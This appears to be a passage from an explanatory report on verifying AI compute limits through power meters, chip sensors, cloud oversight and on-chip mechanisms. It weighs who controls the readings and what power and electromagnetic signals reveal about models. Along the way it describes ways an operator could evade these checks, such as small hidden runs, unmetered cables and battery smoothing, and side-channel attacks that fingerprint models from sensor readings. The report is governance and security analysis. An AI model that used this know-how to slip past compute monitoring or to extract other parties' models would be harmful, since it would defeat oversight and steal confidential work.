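These times are only a rough guide, because the percentages come from A100s and the paper gives no formula for a whole site, where the operator can choose how to spread work among chips. A site meter also records cooling and conversion losses, which add to the uncertainty.

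The step from 116% to 34% also depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, because a slower clock allows a lower voltage, which reduces the energy each operation uses. Without knowing the clock speed, rerunning the declared work leaves the limit at about 100%. The researchers say that no verifier can determine the clock speed today, though an antenna beside the rack might one day read it from the chip's radio emissions. The step to 7.1% depends on an assumption about what the operator wants to compute. The researchers measured the energy of a single language-model layer processing real text, and don't claim that all useful computing uses that much.

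Unlike the running total, the energy check doesn't improve with a longer recording. Random error in the meter averages out, but uncertainty about the energy per operation does not, so the amount of computing that could be hidden grows in proportion to the length of the recording.

A small hidden run could also escape both checks. The day-long results are for a run that takes 90% of the power of a site's AI work, and Kimpson and colleagues never tested the detector on a run that takes less than 20%. A hidden run using 5.9% of the example site could pass the strictest energy check in the table. It would have the computing power of about 590 GPUs and would reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft treaty begins to require approval and monitoring, in less than five hours.

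## Who owns the meter, and what else it reveals

Every check described so far needs readings that the operator hasn't altered, so it matters who controls the sensor. Operators have good reason to resist sensors they don't control, because the readings may reveal more than whether the chips are training.

### Five places to measure

The table compares the measuring points for the example site of 10,000 GPUs in 1,250 servers.

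| Measuring point | Who controls the reading | Access the verifier needs | Devices for the site | How a reading could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sensors | The operator, or the cloud company if a customer rents the chips | Software on each server | None, since every GPU already has sensors | Forged or replayed readings |
| Current probe | The verifier | The inside of each server | 10,000, or a random sample | A second power path to the GPU, or forbidden work on GPUs without a probe |
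| Rack or site meter | The verifier | Each rack, or the main power cable | About 280 for racks, one or a few for the site | An unmetered cable or generator, or batteries that smooth the load |
| Network tap | The verifier, if the tap is passive | The links between servers | At least 1,250 | A link that bypasses the tap |
| Distant observation | The verifier, or the company that sells the images | None | None on site | Work timed to avoid satellite passes, or a hidden building |

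A current probe is the hardest of these to install. Gargiulo and Kulp could clamp one on because their GPU was a card with its own power cable, but many data-centre GPUs plug into a shared circuit board instead. Baker and colleagues warn that measuring each chip precisely may mean altering the server to fit a sensor between the chip and its power supply. They estimate that keeping the margin of error small could mean making and installing a sensor or tap for every data-centre AI chip, millions in all. A few ordinary electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to estimate and subtract the power used by everything except the GPUs.

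Baker and colleagues list using power readings to tell training from inference among fifteen supplementary methods, along with satellite images, because the result is too coarse to settle any of the questions they want a verifier to answer. They would mainly use power sensors to count the hours that chips are active and compare the total with the declared work. The energy checks described earlier show how much undeclared work that comparison can miss.

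A verifier who owns a meter still has to leave it in the operator's building. Baker and colleagues suggest a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows if somebody has opened it, with cameras to watch it. A tamper-proof enclosure, which keeps people out, is much harder to build. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and check the readings against the site's cooling and electrical equipment. They could read the logs on site under the operator's supervision, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites, so that no data leave over a network. In return, the operator could examine a random sample of the meters to make sure that they do only what both sides agreed. A broken seal proves that somebody interfered with the meter but not that the operator was training a model, so an agreement has to specify the consequences of a broken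 seal. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear agreements can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

### Who would do the measuring

In March 2024, Heim and colleagues argued that cloud companies should monitor their customers' computing, much as banks must keep records, verify customers' identities and act against illicit transfers. A cloud company would help secure its customers' models, record how much computing they use, check what the largest jobs are, and cut off customers who break the rules. The company already has the data it needs, so this would require no new sensors or on-site inspectors.

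Executive Order 14110 had already started on the record-keeping part by directing the US government to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers, but the scheme lost its main legal support when the order ended in January 2025. In Europe, Erben and colleagues suggested in 2025 that cloud companies might be able to verify a developer's computing use without seeing proprietary information. They wrote as outside experts, so this is not the European Commission's position. The AI Act places the duty to notify on the company that provides the model, not the company that rents out the chips.

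Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to AI companies that run their own data centres, so that a developer couldn't escape them by calling its computing internal. But a regulator would then have to trust the firm's own readings. Heim and colleagues also say other countries would have to adopt similar rules, or developers could move their training to places with weaker oversight.

States that distrust each other would need a different arrangement. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification at its center because the members would not trust each other. For Baker and colleagues, the verifier could be a rival state or an international agency. If states inspect each other, each would want a sensor that is easy to check. Baker and colleagues therefore want all parties to use the same simple, open-source design, and perhaps to develop it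 together. An inspectorate would probably still need outside help, since the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

The last option is to build the checks into the chip. Each GPU would sign a record of its jobs, so the verifier would learn which code and data produced a model instead of interpreting a power curve. In a stronger version, the chip would block work that breaks the rules. Baker and colleagues think these mechanisms offer the clearest view of what a chip is doing but have the worst security problems. The same chip would do the work and report on it, and the company that designed or made it might be on the other side of the agreement. If the security features of existing chips prove too weak, operators might have to replace the chips, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for four million H100s. A chip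 that can block work also gives whoever controls it a way to shut down a rival's computing, so they suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Cloud companies are the easiest choice to own the meter when the concern is a customer who rents chips. Between rival governments, a verifier with its own meters has the strongest position for now, because it doesn't have to trust the operator's software or the chip's designer. But it needs physical access, which a government can refuse.

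### No trial at a working data centre

As of October 2026, no government, AI company or international body appears to have tested physical measurement as a check on a working data centre, or committed to doing so. Researchers ran this year's detection experiments on small numbers of GPUs or in simulation.

Gargiulo and Kulp published all 1,610 of their recordings so that others can develop stronger disguises and detectors. Amodo Design, which hosted their GPU, offers researchers access to GPUs with measuring equipment attached. Baker and colleagues say pilot programmes are still needed, and suggest that companies volunteer for them or that government AI safety institutes take part. A pilot at one large cluster could measure the false-alarm rate on real serving workloads, and would show whether an operator can tolerate the seals and inspections.

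### What else the signals give away

Gargiulo and Kulp cite three studies that recovered information about a model from the physical signals of the chip running it. Together, these studies recovered the architecture of neural networks (the number, type and arrangement of their layers) and in some cases the weights (the trained parameters), and somebody with both could copy the model. Maia and colleagues (2022) used magnetic fields. Xiao and colleagues (2026) and Horváth and colleagues (2026) measured electromagnetic emissions, including from a distance, so the sensor doesn't have to touch the GPU.

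In other studies, researchers have reconstructed users' text from the routing in mixture-of-experts models, the record of which experts processed each token. Gargiulo and Kulp cite Ding and colleagues (2025) and a 2026 study that Kulp wrote with Amir Nuriyev. An observer with a power meter would first have to recover that routing from the readings, which would take far more detail than a building's total power provides.

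Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) took only about seven readings a second, so their work matters most for proposals to use slow sensors. They considered an attacker who rents part of a GPU while another customer uses the rest. The chip's software keeps the two customers' memory and computation separate, but the power and temperature sensors cover the whole chip, and any user can read them without special privileges.

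The researchers trained a neural network to identify a model from these readings. It identified the model family correctly 95% of the time for language models and 91% for vision models. It was always right about the number of layers and the number of attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that relate words or image patches to each other. Accuracy stayed above 89% when other programs were running on the GPU. The researchers then used the leaked details to build substitutes for the vision models, and images designed to fool a substitute also fooled the original about 93% of the time.

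The attack was limited to a list of models whose readings the network had already learned, from 100 recordings of each. The language models the researchers name have at most about three billion parameters. They didn't recover weights or users' text. An unreleased frontier model would not be on anyone's list, though the readings might still reveal something about its size.

Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA, which replied that customers should disable these sensor readings in more security-sensitive uses. That advice conflicts with monitoring through chip sensors, because an operator who follows it has no readings to give a verifier and can cite a legitimate security reason for not having them.

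### How well the remedies work

Verifiers can reply that they don't need fast measurements. The site-level detector of Kimpson and colleagues works with two readings a second, five million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe collected. But slow sampling alone doesn't protect the model on a single GPU, because Chaudhuri and colleagues needed only seven readings a second, fewer than the ten a typical site meter takes.

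A meter farther from the chips protects confidentiality better. Kimpson and colleagues assume a 0.5% measurement error, which at the example site's peak of 7 megawatts is about 35 kilowatts, as much as 50 GPUs draw at full power. That error would hide the pattern from one customer's model on one GPU. For a rack of 36 GPUs drawing about 25 kilowatts, the same relative error is only about 126 watts, so a rack meter could pick up large changes on a single GPU. If batteries force the verifier to move its meter closer to the chips, the operator also loses some confidentiality.

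Adding up the power of many GPUs doesn't hide a synchronous training run, however. Suppose that a site meter shows one training step a second at the example site. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for each chip, the site does about 10^19 operations per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so

parameters × tokens per step ≈ 10^19 / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^18.

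A competitor who saw the readings couldn't tell whether the run was training a model with a trillion parameters on 1.7 million tokens per step or a model half that size on twice as many tokens. The competitor would still learn when the run began, how often it stopped and roughly how much computing it used, all of which a company may want to keep secret before a release.

The benefit of slower sampling is less clear for the current probe. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector can work with about 38,000 readings a second, but no published test shows whether recordings at that speed still reveal a model's architecture or weights.

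Processing the readings inside the meter would keep the raw data from the verifier. A meter that takes two readings a second produces 172,800 a day. Kimpson and colleagues' detector and running total reduce these to a single decision about whether to raise an alarm. The operator has to be sure that the device does nothing else, so it helps that the calculation can run on a very simple processor. Baker and colleagues expect a chip that analyses data to be harder to inspect than a plain sensor.

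They also describe a *trusted cluster*, a small group of computers that the verifier supplies and runs in a room where the operator controls everything that leaves. The operator could block cables and radio signals and check people for storage devices on their way out. This setup suits heavier analysis, such as rerunning part of a declared job, but is probably more than a site meter needs.

A meter that releases only a yes or no reveals the least, provided that both sides fix the question in advance. If the verifier could change the software, it could ask whether the site was running a particular company's model and still receive only a yes or no. Baker and colleagues note that an operator who knows the tests can predict what information should leave the site and check that nothing else does. But knowing the tests also helps an operator disguise its workload.

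An alarm without the recording behind it is also a poor basis for an accusation, because the operator will dispute it and the verifier can't check for an innocent cause, such as a large batch job. One solution would be to keep the recordings sealed on site and open them only after an alarm, with both sides present. That is easy for a site meter, because a year of readings at two a second takes up about 130 megabytes. Full-speed recordings from the current probe would fill 1.7 terabytes a day for each GPU, so the verifier would have to store them at a lower sampling rate or discard most of the evidence before anyone could dispute it.
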